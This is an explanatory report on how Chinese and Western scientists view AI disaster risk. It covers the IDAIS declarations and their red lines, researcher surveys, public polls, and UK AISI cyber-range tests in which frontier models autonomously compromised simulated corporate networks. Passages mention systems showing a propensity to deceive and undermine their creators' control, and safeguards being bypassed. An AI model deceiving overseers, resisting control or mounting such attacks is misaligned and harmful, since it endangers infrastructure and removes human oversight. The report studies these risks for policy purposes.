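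Weng proposes transparency about algorithms and data to help investigators find out who was responsible after an accident. He also proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems to help prevent accidents, and rules to stop lasting harms, such as heavy energy use and the breakdown of social ties, from passing to later generations. He means something different by the Chernobyl comparison than Landymore does, because he is concerned about lasting damage to society rather than to AI's reputation. Feedbagel's headline misdescribes the Wired interviews, but a Chinese scholar had warned of an AI Chernobyl a year earlier.

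## Statements that Chinese and Western scientists signed together

In April 2026, a group of Chinese and Western scientists signed a declaration in London that compares an AI disaster to Chernobyl. The signers warned that a serious catastrophe would do enormous direct harm and would also be "catastrophic for public trust in AI systems". They added that Chernobyl still hurts nuclear power's reputation, although modern reactors are vastly safer. The signers included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the internet company Baidu. The declaration is much better evidence that leading Chinese researchers fear a Chernobyl moment than the coverage of Wired's interviews, in which no Chinese source mentions public trust. Tsinghua published the text on 27 May, so Casper may have had it in mind in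 June when he said that almost everyone in AI agreed on the point.

The declaration came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Yao and Zhang founded in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Diplomats call this a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts from rival countries talk without officially representing their governments. As evidence, a signed statement has one advantage over an interview, because everyone who signs has seen the whole text and no reporter has chosen which sentence to print.

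### The first four meetings

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signers of the first four statements. (Zhang is missing from the Venice list, although he took part.)

| Meeting | Signers | From China | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Misuse soon, loss of control later |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Both, expressed as five "red lines" |
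| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | Both, with plans for emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Loss of control through deception |

Americans were never the majority of the Western signers. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most famous, work in Canada, and others came from Britain and Singapore. Chinese companies were better represented than American ones. Zhang Peng, the founder of Z.ai, and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba signed. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only employee of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google on any of the four lists.

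CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, contains the full Oxford text in English and Chinese. The signers wrote that people could easily bypass the safety filters then in use and that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control. In the English text, they wrote that they believed AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese text uses *will* instead of *may*. This may only have been a translator's choice, but it counts against the suspicion that Chinese readers got a softened version.

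The Oxford signers wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, to provide for independent audits, and to have the power to shut down any system that crossed a red line. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

They did not say where the red lines should be. Five months later, the signers of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five. No AI system should:

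- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

Developers would have to prove that their models stayed within these limits, and countries could shut out the products of any state whose rules fell short. Huang Tiejun of BAAI signed, though his timetable for AI ends with humans as a possibly inferior species. The first red line permits self-improvement as long as people approve it and help, so his signature conflicts less with that timetable than it seems to.

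IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, proposes requiring developers to submit a safety case if their model passes an early-warning threshold. A safety case is a quantitative argument that convinces other scientists the design is safe, and engineers in other dangerous industries already make them. The statement also calls for research into ways for states to check each other's claims, such as audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such checks, a government that slowed down would have to trust its rival to do the same. The statement asks states to report serious incidents and draw up a joint plan for responding to them. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025),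 published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits the Oxford and Beijing statements with informing earlier official negotiations, but nobody has shown that IDAIS influenced the 2026 agreement.

The Shanghai signers were the first to describe early signs of loss of control, writing that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future, and interprets the change as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, so this interpretation is partly a participant's view, though the wording did change.

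### The London declaration

The fifth meeting, on AI-enabled attacks, took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full declaration in both languages. The signers argued that AI was enabling more people to do harm and increasing the damage they could do. They said some models could already do in hours what takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit security holes in every major operating system and browser. Far more people would therefore be able to carry out attacks on hospitals or power grids that once required a government's resources.

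The signers forecast that, on current trends, "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could still prevent society-wide damage. In the Chinese version, some damage is already hard to avoid.

The lag between closed and open models makes the forecast plausible. If the best closed models had such skills in April 2026, and open-weight models trail by four to eight months, anyone with the hardware could have them between August and December. The lag may be longer for hacking, one of the Chinese models' weaker subjects in the US government's tests, but some months would still remain before the forecast year ends in April 2027. However, someone with a capable model may still be unable to carry out an attack. The forecast will also be hard to score, because the signers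 gave no probability and did not list the state-level abilities they meant. The meaning of "minimal capacity" is unclear too. The Chinese declaration refers to actors with very limited resources, while Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) refers to minimal *technical* capacity. A gang with plenty of money but no programmers would fit only the second description.

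The signers' main proposal was to give defenders a head start. Governments and developers would agree on a level of hacking ability that triggers testing before release. If a model reached that level, the developer would delay general release and give vetted defenders early access, so they could find and repair security holes before attackers had the same tool. After release, the developer would check the identities of users who wanted the most dangerous abilities. The signers wanted a legal agreement to set the thresholds because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They also asked governments to strengthen critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to test models, and share information about attacks with one another.

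They expected biological misuse to follow the same course more slowly. They wrote that in two years the best models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting, and that by mid-2025 models could help non-experts with some laboratory steps. The signers wanted compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers would notice a customer trying to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. For open-weight models, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data. They admitted that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge, which fits Casper's finding that even the best safeguards do not survive much retraining.

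The Chernobyl passage, which follows these proposals, ends in English with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake". The Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. That is about a tenth of the money and ten times as many lives, so neither figure can be a careful estimate that the group agreed on.

Loss of control was the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, but the declaration mentions it only once, near the end, as a risk that the trouble in cybersecurity should warn us about. The signers probably still worried about it, since this meeting was about attacks and the four founders had all signed the Shanghai statement. The change of subject probably made agreement easier, because the declaration is about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, whom both governments want to stop. It does not deal with hacking by states, which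 Washington and Beijing regularly accuse each other of.

The funding requests also became easier to accept over time. In Oxford and Beijing, the signers wanted a third of research budgets to go to safety. In Venice, they asked for "a significant fraction" of the world's AI research spending. In London, they asked for "sustained investment" without giving a number, so nobody can say whether a company has met the request.

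### The Capitol Hill meeting and the call to prohibit superintelligence

Less than two weeks after the London meeting, on the evening of 29 April, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a public discussion at the US Capitol with two Chinese and two Western researchers. The Chinese researchers joined online at seven in the morning on 30 April, their time. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes the event as a break from both parties' habit of treating AI as a race between the US and China.

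Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four speakers thought Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, put the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI much higher than 20 percent. He said the US regulated sandwiches more strictly than AI companies, called for proper regulation of those companies, and rejected competition with China as an excuse not to regulate them. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said there was an "acute crisis" and that governments had done little after three years of warnings. According to Responsible Statecraft, he thought companies could build superintelligence within five years, after which people would struggle to stay at all relevant in society.

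Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, made the most practical proposals. He wanted the two countries to set up "safe zones" for cooperation despite their rivalry. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from the institute Xue heads, says that these would cover safety technology, mutual recognition of standards and shared monitoring of risks. Xue's own answers in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) add emergency protocols. He gives no probability of disaster in these answers, and says uncertainty about the risks is one reason international efforts have been weak. But his institute used "existential AI risks" in a headline on its website, so the phrase is evidently not taboo at a leading Chinese university.

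Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, went further. In the transcript published by Pekingnology, he said that nobody had scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe, that AI should never make decisions about nuclear weapons, and that consensus was no longer enough and scientists now needed measures that governments could carry out. He also suggested that results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing may make it impossible to prove any AI completely safe. This argument is shaky because those results rule out a single method that settles every such question for every program, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular program meets a specification. The harder problem, which underlies Diffie's and Barto's warnings in Beijing, is that nobody knows how to write the specification.

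Zeng reminded the audience that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, of which Tegmark is president, organised the statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. This demand is simpler and more radical than anything from IDAIS, whose signers mostly wanted conditions on development. The Chinese signatures matter because Americans who object to a ban usually say that China would ignore it. The two signatures show that respected people in China have supported stopping, at least for now, but they don't settle the objection, since neither man can commit his government and a ban would suit whichever country was behind.

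### How much a signature proves

People attend IDAIS by invitation. The organisers want a joint statement on extreme risks, so they have little reason to invite people who think such risks are science fiction, and those people would have little reason to come. The signatory lists, like Wired's interviews, cannot show how common the concern is, which would take surveys to measure.

The lists also overlap heavily. The first four contain 106 signatures from only 58 people, 25 of them from China. Bengio, Russell and Yao signed all five statements. Xue, Zeng and Tegmark had each signed at least two before they met on Capitol Hill. Some signers also appear in other international texts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Hu Naying, from a Chinese state research academy, and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, both of whom had signed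 in Shanghai. Counting each statement as separate evidence therefore mostly counts the same people again. But eleven of the 32 Shanghai signers had not signed before, and eight of those eleven were from China.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) has 420 signers and calls for stronger containment of models that can hack. Of the first hundred names in alphabetical order, only one, Duan Haixin of Tsinghua, works in China. The share among all signers may be higher, because common Chinese surnames such as Li, Wang and Zhang come later in the alphabet. Chinese scientists probably appear in such numbers on the IDAIS lists because the organisers spent years inviting them, not because they readily sign open letters.

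A joint statement can also hide disagreement. On Capitol Hill, Zeng told Krueger that he saw the future very differently. Zeng thought superintelligence could turn out "super altruistic" and that people might become more humane alongside it, whereas Krueger expected people to lose their place in the world. Both could still sign a sentence about serious risks from superintelligence. Taking part in a meeting also doesn't always mean signing its statement. Zhou Bowen attended the 2025 meeting, which his Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to host, but he is not on the list of signers. He may have objected to something or left early.

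The statements also don't bind anyone who signs them. Zhang Peng agreed in March 2024 that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their models would not cross the red lines. His company later published the weights of GLM-5.2. That may have been a responsible decision, but the statement he signed gave nobody the right to check whether it was.

The usual reply is that signing is risky for the Chinese, because many of them hold senior posts, and people in such posts are careful about signing a text that might embarrass the leadership. Xue advises the government, Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and two of the Shanghai signers work at the state academy that helps to write China's AI standards. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials who heard the Beijing proposals "expressed enthusiasm" about them. That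 account comes from the organisers' side, but no signer is known to have got into trouble.

If Chinese signers are careful to stay within official limits, their signatures are good evidence of what Beijing tolerates but, like Lin's remarks to Wired, weaker evidence of private belief. By the summer of 2026, the official position had also moved close to the signers' warnings about loss of control. The day after the Shanghai meeting ended, Premier Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping calling for better measures "to forestall loss of control".

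The most informative parts of these statements are those that go against Chinese interests. In London, Yao and Zhang signed a call for legally binding delays before the release of dangerous models, especially open-weight ones. Such a rule would restrict China's leading companies more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither man had an obvious political or commercial reason to ask for it, so they probably meant it.

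## How widespread the concern is in each country

Only surveys can show whether the researchers who spoke to Wired or signed joint statements are typical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest published survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 the team emailed everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 18,500 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Respondents who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio and a Stephen Casper, very probably the one who later spoke to Wired.

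Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There were three versions of the question, and nobody saw more than one:

| What causes the catastrophe | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
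| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates.

The median in the middle row is higher than the median for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could happen. Each person saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves, but they evidently didn't have settled estimates. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. A median of 5% therefore probably means something like "unlikely, but worth worrying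 about" rather than a literal one in twenty.

Thomas Dietterich, a well-known machine learning researcher, declined to take part in the survey because of how the organisers had framed the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply. The organisers tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague about the subject and offering $50 for a response, and they found no sign of a large bias. Even if everyone who ignored the email would have put the risk below 10%, 6 to 8% of those contacted, or over a thousand researchers, would still have put it at 10% or more.

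All of this is about extinction. No published survey of researchers seems to include a question about a Chernobyl moment, which would be a far smaller disaster. The closest question is about how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. For AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Despite this concern, respondents did not clearly favor slowing down. About 35% would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed more slowly, and 38% if it progressed faster.

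### Researchers in China and the United States

Grace and colleagues did not publish separate results for China, and it seems no one else who surveyed AI researchers has either. They did group respondents by where they took their first degree. Those who studied in Asia gave a median 10% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for both North America and Europe. They also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the others did. Asked more generally about the long-run effects of such machines, they gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance, the same as everyone else, but gave "extremely good" outcomes 15%, compared with 10% for those who studied in North America.

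This is the best available hint about Chinese researchers, but a weak one. Asia also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and the comparison counts as Asian the many people who studied in China but now work in America.

The other evidence about Chinese researchers points the opposite way, and there is even less of it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, conducted in August and September 2025. (Krueger is the same David Krueger who spoke on Capitol Hill.) The interviewers asked about an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement behind talk of a race. Participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism. A professor from China had raised the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that people thought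 it impossible or years away. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money".

Field and colleagues rightly call this part of their findings speculative. Most people who comment on Weibo are not AI researchers. Someone can also dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion and still seriously worry about what hackers might do to a power grid.

Their interviews are more informative about the United States, where they also found a divide. Everyone they interviewed at the leading AI companies had thought about AI that improves itself, and said that colleagues discussed it regularly and that their leaders encouraged this. Academics had often given it little thought. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, and another said that anyone who raised it in a university risked a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot".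 Participants from Germany and Britain described similar scepticism in their countries. The divide may therefore be between a few companies around San Francisco and nearly everyone else, rather than between America and China. However, Grace and colleagues found the same 5% median in industry and academia, though their "industry" group included many companies that build nothing close to a frontier model.

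Sceptics may also know less about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, another survey, found that many experts in machine learning had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In Grace and colleagues' survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already fear something tend to think about it more.

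Casper and Lin do not seem unusual in believing that AI could do very serious harm. A similar view was common among researchers in 2023, and nothing suggests it was less common among those who had studied in Asia. It is unknown whether the view is as common among people now working in Beijing or Hangzhou.

### What the public thinks

Polls of the public are far more common, and they show a large difference between the countries. *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, against less than 45% of Americans. It also cites a 2025 study by the accounting firm KPMG and an Australian university, in which 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI's output at work and 88% used AI deliberately, compared with 52% and 48% of Americans. International polls often reach people in China who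 are richer, better educated and more urban than average, but that could hardly explain a gap of forty points.

Students at China's two most prestigious universities gave similar answers. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Four in five agreed AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Yet about 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. The students worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then threats to human existence.

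Such polls don't show that Chinese researchers are unafraid, partly because the questions differ. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer, but sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, can still say that the benefits outweigh the harms. On The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse mentioned a Chinese survey whose respondents thought AGI might threaten human existence but wanted it developed anyway, because they believed people could largely control the risk. The public also has less information than researchers do. In the one comparison of researchers by region, those who had studied in Asia gave the higher estimates of risk, the opposite of the pattern in the polls.

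Researchers may know something about how likely an AI disaster is, but the public's reaction will determine what happens to trust in AI afterwards. That trust is much higher in China than in the US, so it could fall much further there.

Tse thinks Chinese people are optimistic because technology and growth have been good to them. Within his parents' lifetime, he said, income per person rose more than 140-fold and extreme poverty almost vanished. Qian thinks many Chinese people learned from the mass layoffs of the 1990s that nobody can stop such upheavals and that the only permissible response is to adapt. With youth unemployment near 17%, a person who is terrified of losing a job to AI may learn to use it as eagerly as an enthusiast would, and a pollster would have trouble telling them apart. Both explanations are plausible, but if Qian is right, the polls are a less reliable measure of trust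 in AI than they seem.

### The case that fear is rare in China

Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears people in the American AI industry argue that the US should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Whether China would slow down depends partly on how many people there are worried.

After several heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, journalists examined China's reaction. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Lily Kuo, contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that nobody can stop with how Beijing might respond, by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. According to Newtalk's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the article, many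 Chinese people can hardly imagine the Communist Party losing control of a technology, because they watched it lock down whole cities during the pandemic. Afra Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, asked how anyone could persuade a party with that much power over society to fear an AI running on a computer.

This is a quite convincing explanation of why people feel safe, but not a very good argument that they are safe. A government that can shut down its own internet still can't shut down a server in another country, and anyone, anywhere can download China's open-weight models. A shutdown also can't undo a cyberattack that has already happened.

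Kuo also found suspicion that the warnings were an excuse to hold China back. The suspicion has some basis, since Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had written in the Financial Times that democracies should keep their lead over authoritarian countries while they slowed down, partly by refusing to sell China powerful chips. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), likewise reports that Chinese developers dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy and regarded loss of control as an American problem.

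These reports have the same weakness as Wired's, because a journalist who looks for sceptics will find some. Much of the reported scepticism was also about slowing down at a rival's request, which someone who fears an AI disaster could refuse to do too.

Some of it was also scepticism about rogue AI in particular. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that two days before her column appeared, the minister of state security published an essay on six risks from AI, including one to the regime itself. Beijing is therefore worried about AI, even if extinction isn't its main concern.

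### Liang, Xu and Chinese safety research

The evidence on the other side includes remarks by two of the best-known people in Chinese technology, both reported in Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (1 October 2026). One is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who co-authored a paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". Thorbecke presents this as a blunt warning, and it may be one, but engineers who build secure systems routinely treat any program they haven't checked as untrusted, without alarm. The word shows that Liang's company takes misbehaving agents seriously as an engineering problem, but not that he fears a catastrophe.

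The other is Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, whose remark is even less of a warning. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei makes AI chips, so a faster pace would help its business.

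Xu's remark is more interesting as a theory of why fear is rare. If working with very capable models frightens people, Chinese developers would become frightened later than Americans because their models are behind. Interviews by Field and colleagues give the theory some support. One researcher said that people in the leading companies took rapid progress seriously because they had seen it year after year, while outsiders' reasons for doubting it kept proving false. If Xu is right, the lag of four to eight months means that in the first half of 2027 Chinese developers should express the alarm that American developers expressed in September. If they don't, culture or politics would explain the difference better than the lag.

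Research is better evidence of concern than remarks, because it takes time and money. In spring 2024, Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models and identified 11 key research groups. By autumn 2025, Tse said, it had documented about 31 groups that had published at least a few papers on AI safety, most of them in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. The two counts may use different standards, so the number of groups did not necessarily triple. Thirty-one is also not many for a country with nearly 1,000 large language models, a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that Thorbecke cites. But the field had barely existed a few years earlier, and it now had established groups in all the main centres of Chinese AI.

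The counts may miss some relevant work. Thorbecke mentions Qian's argument that China is further along with self-improving AI than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Searching Chinese papers or speeches for Silicon Valley's terms could therefore miss both the research and the worries about it.

Leaders who call for more work on AI safety don't always head institutes that do much of it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a blog post about three senior figures, contrasts two heads of state-backed institutes. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory argues for what he calls the "AI-45° Law", that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. His laboratory has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. Huang Tiejun of BAAI has said that people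 should invest as much in dealing with risks as in development, but his institute has not produced much safety research.

### Reading public statements

Chinese statements about AI, whether worried or relaxed, can't be read simply as what the speaker thinks. The blog post explains that sensible people avoid contradicting the party's guidelines in public, and that a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership hasn't made up its mind, experts have a good deal of freedom, and their choice of topics is some evidence of their real views.

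The date of a statement therefore matters. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of very primitive ones. He said this before ChatGPT came out and well before the country's leaders talked about loss of control, so he probably wasn't repeating an official position. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gave him another reason to raise the subject. The same statement made in 2026 would be weaker evidence of the speaker's own concern, because the speaker would also have been agreeing with President Xi.

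Expressions of scepticism should be discounted in the same way. By September 2026 Beijing was calling the American warnings "fearmongering", so a Chinese executive who told a reporter that the Americans were exaggerating was also repeating the official line. The authorities still allowed Chinese media to report doomsday warnings, as long as they came from Americans. On 10 September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

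Most of the statements the blog post reviews were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, with no attempt to promote them abroad. That is a good reason to doubt what some Westerners suspect, that Chinese experts only talk about safety to trick foreigners into slowing down. Vanity is more likely to distort the statements. Some experts may want to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little to say about it.

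Statements against Chinese interests are again the most convincing. In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. He later changed his emphasis, saying that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. No prominent Chinese developer is known to have called in 2026 for China to slow down by itself. That is probably the best evidence that fear there is limited, or at least that people don't feel free to act on it.

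American statements are distorted in different ways, mostly by commercial interests. Zhou Zhou's *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the American debate as a struggle over who gets to define danger and write the rules. This seems partly right. A leading company might welcome a pause that preserved its lead, and saying that a product could end the world also implies that it is powerful. Some of Field and colleagues' participants similarly said that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate what their models can do. But the hardware companies that, as Zhou notes, publicly rejected the warnings may also have had commercial motives, since a slowdown would mean fewer orders for chips.

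Anthropic warned potential investors of existential dangers in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Thorbecke. It is hard to tell how much concern this reflects, because companies list everything that could conceivably go wrong in such documents to avoid being sued over omissions. The Anthropic researcher who quit and warned that people building AI believe it could "kill us all" is more persuasive, at least about that researcher's own beliefs, because quitting such a job means giving up a lot of money. American academics have a reason to sound less worried than they are. One of Field and colleagues' participants said that people in a university couldn't discuss these ideas for fear of losing their funding.

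## What tests of AI models show

Controlled tests measure what AI models can already do, while surveys and signed statements record researchers' expectations, which can be wrong. A large cyberattack is the easiest of the feared disasters to simulate, because a copy of a computer network behaves much like a real one and nobody gets hurt when it fails.

The most realistic tests take place in a cyber range, a simulated network with working machines, user accounts and security controls. Testers place an AI agent on one machine, give it a goal, such as taking control of the servers that hold a company's research, and let it work alone. They set the number of attempts and limit how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) the agent can use per attempt. They also choose whether to keep the model's safeguards on. These are the training and filters that normally make it refuse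 to help with hacking. With the safeguards off, the test measures what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them, which may be far more than it would do for an ordinary customer.

Older tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, are much simpler because the model only has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a single system. An attack on a whole company can take dozens of steps. A model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time and could never retry would complete all of a 32-step attack only 0.95³² ≈ 19% of the time. Success in a range therefore depends heavily on noticing mistakes and recovering from them.

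### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from three ranges between April and December 2026. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced but held back, was the first model to do so. The second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that control physical machinery. The third, Zero Energy, is the hardest.

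| Published | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
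| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The increase from three successes in ten attempts to six might have been luck, because three in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. The older version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure there revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

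The first two ranges were also easy targets because they had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter hacking tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year.

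Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that AISI could no longer measure them well. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The exact doubling time is also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. The general speed is easier to believe, because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a doubling time of 4.2 months on a similar but broader set of software tasks.

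### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had left a weak route for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models found their own way through in every run that finished. A technical fault cut short one other run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

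*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to succeed, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, which many headlines cited, took five hours and cost about $50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, sixty attempts would cost about $10,000, so money would not be much of an obstacle even for a small criminal gang.

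How the models worked may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Known defences can often stop a model that only repeats known attacks, but are less likely to stop one that does original research.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence about this network, because such a streak would happen less than one time in twenty if the true success rate were below 78%. The results are weaker evidence about other networks, because all 23 successes by the two models were against the same one.

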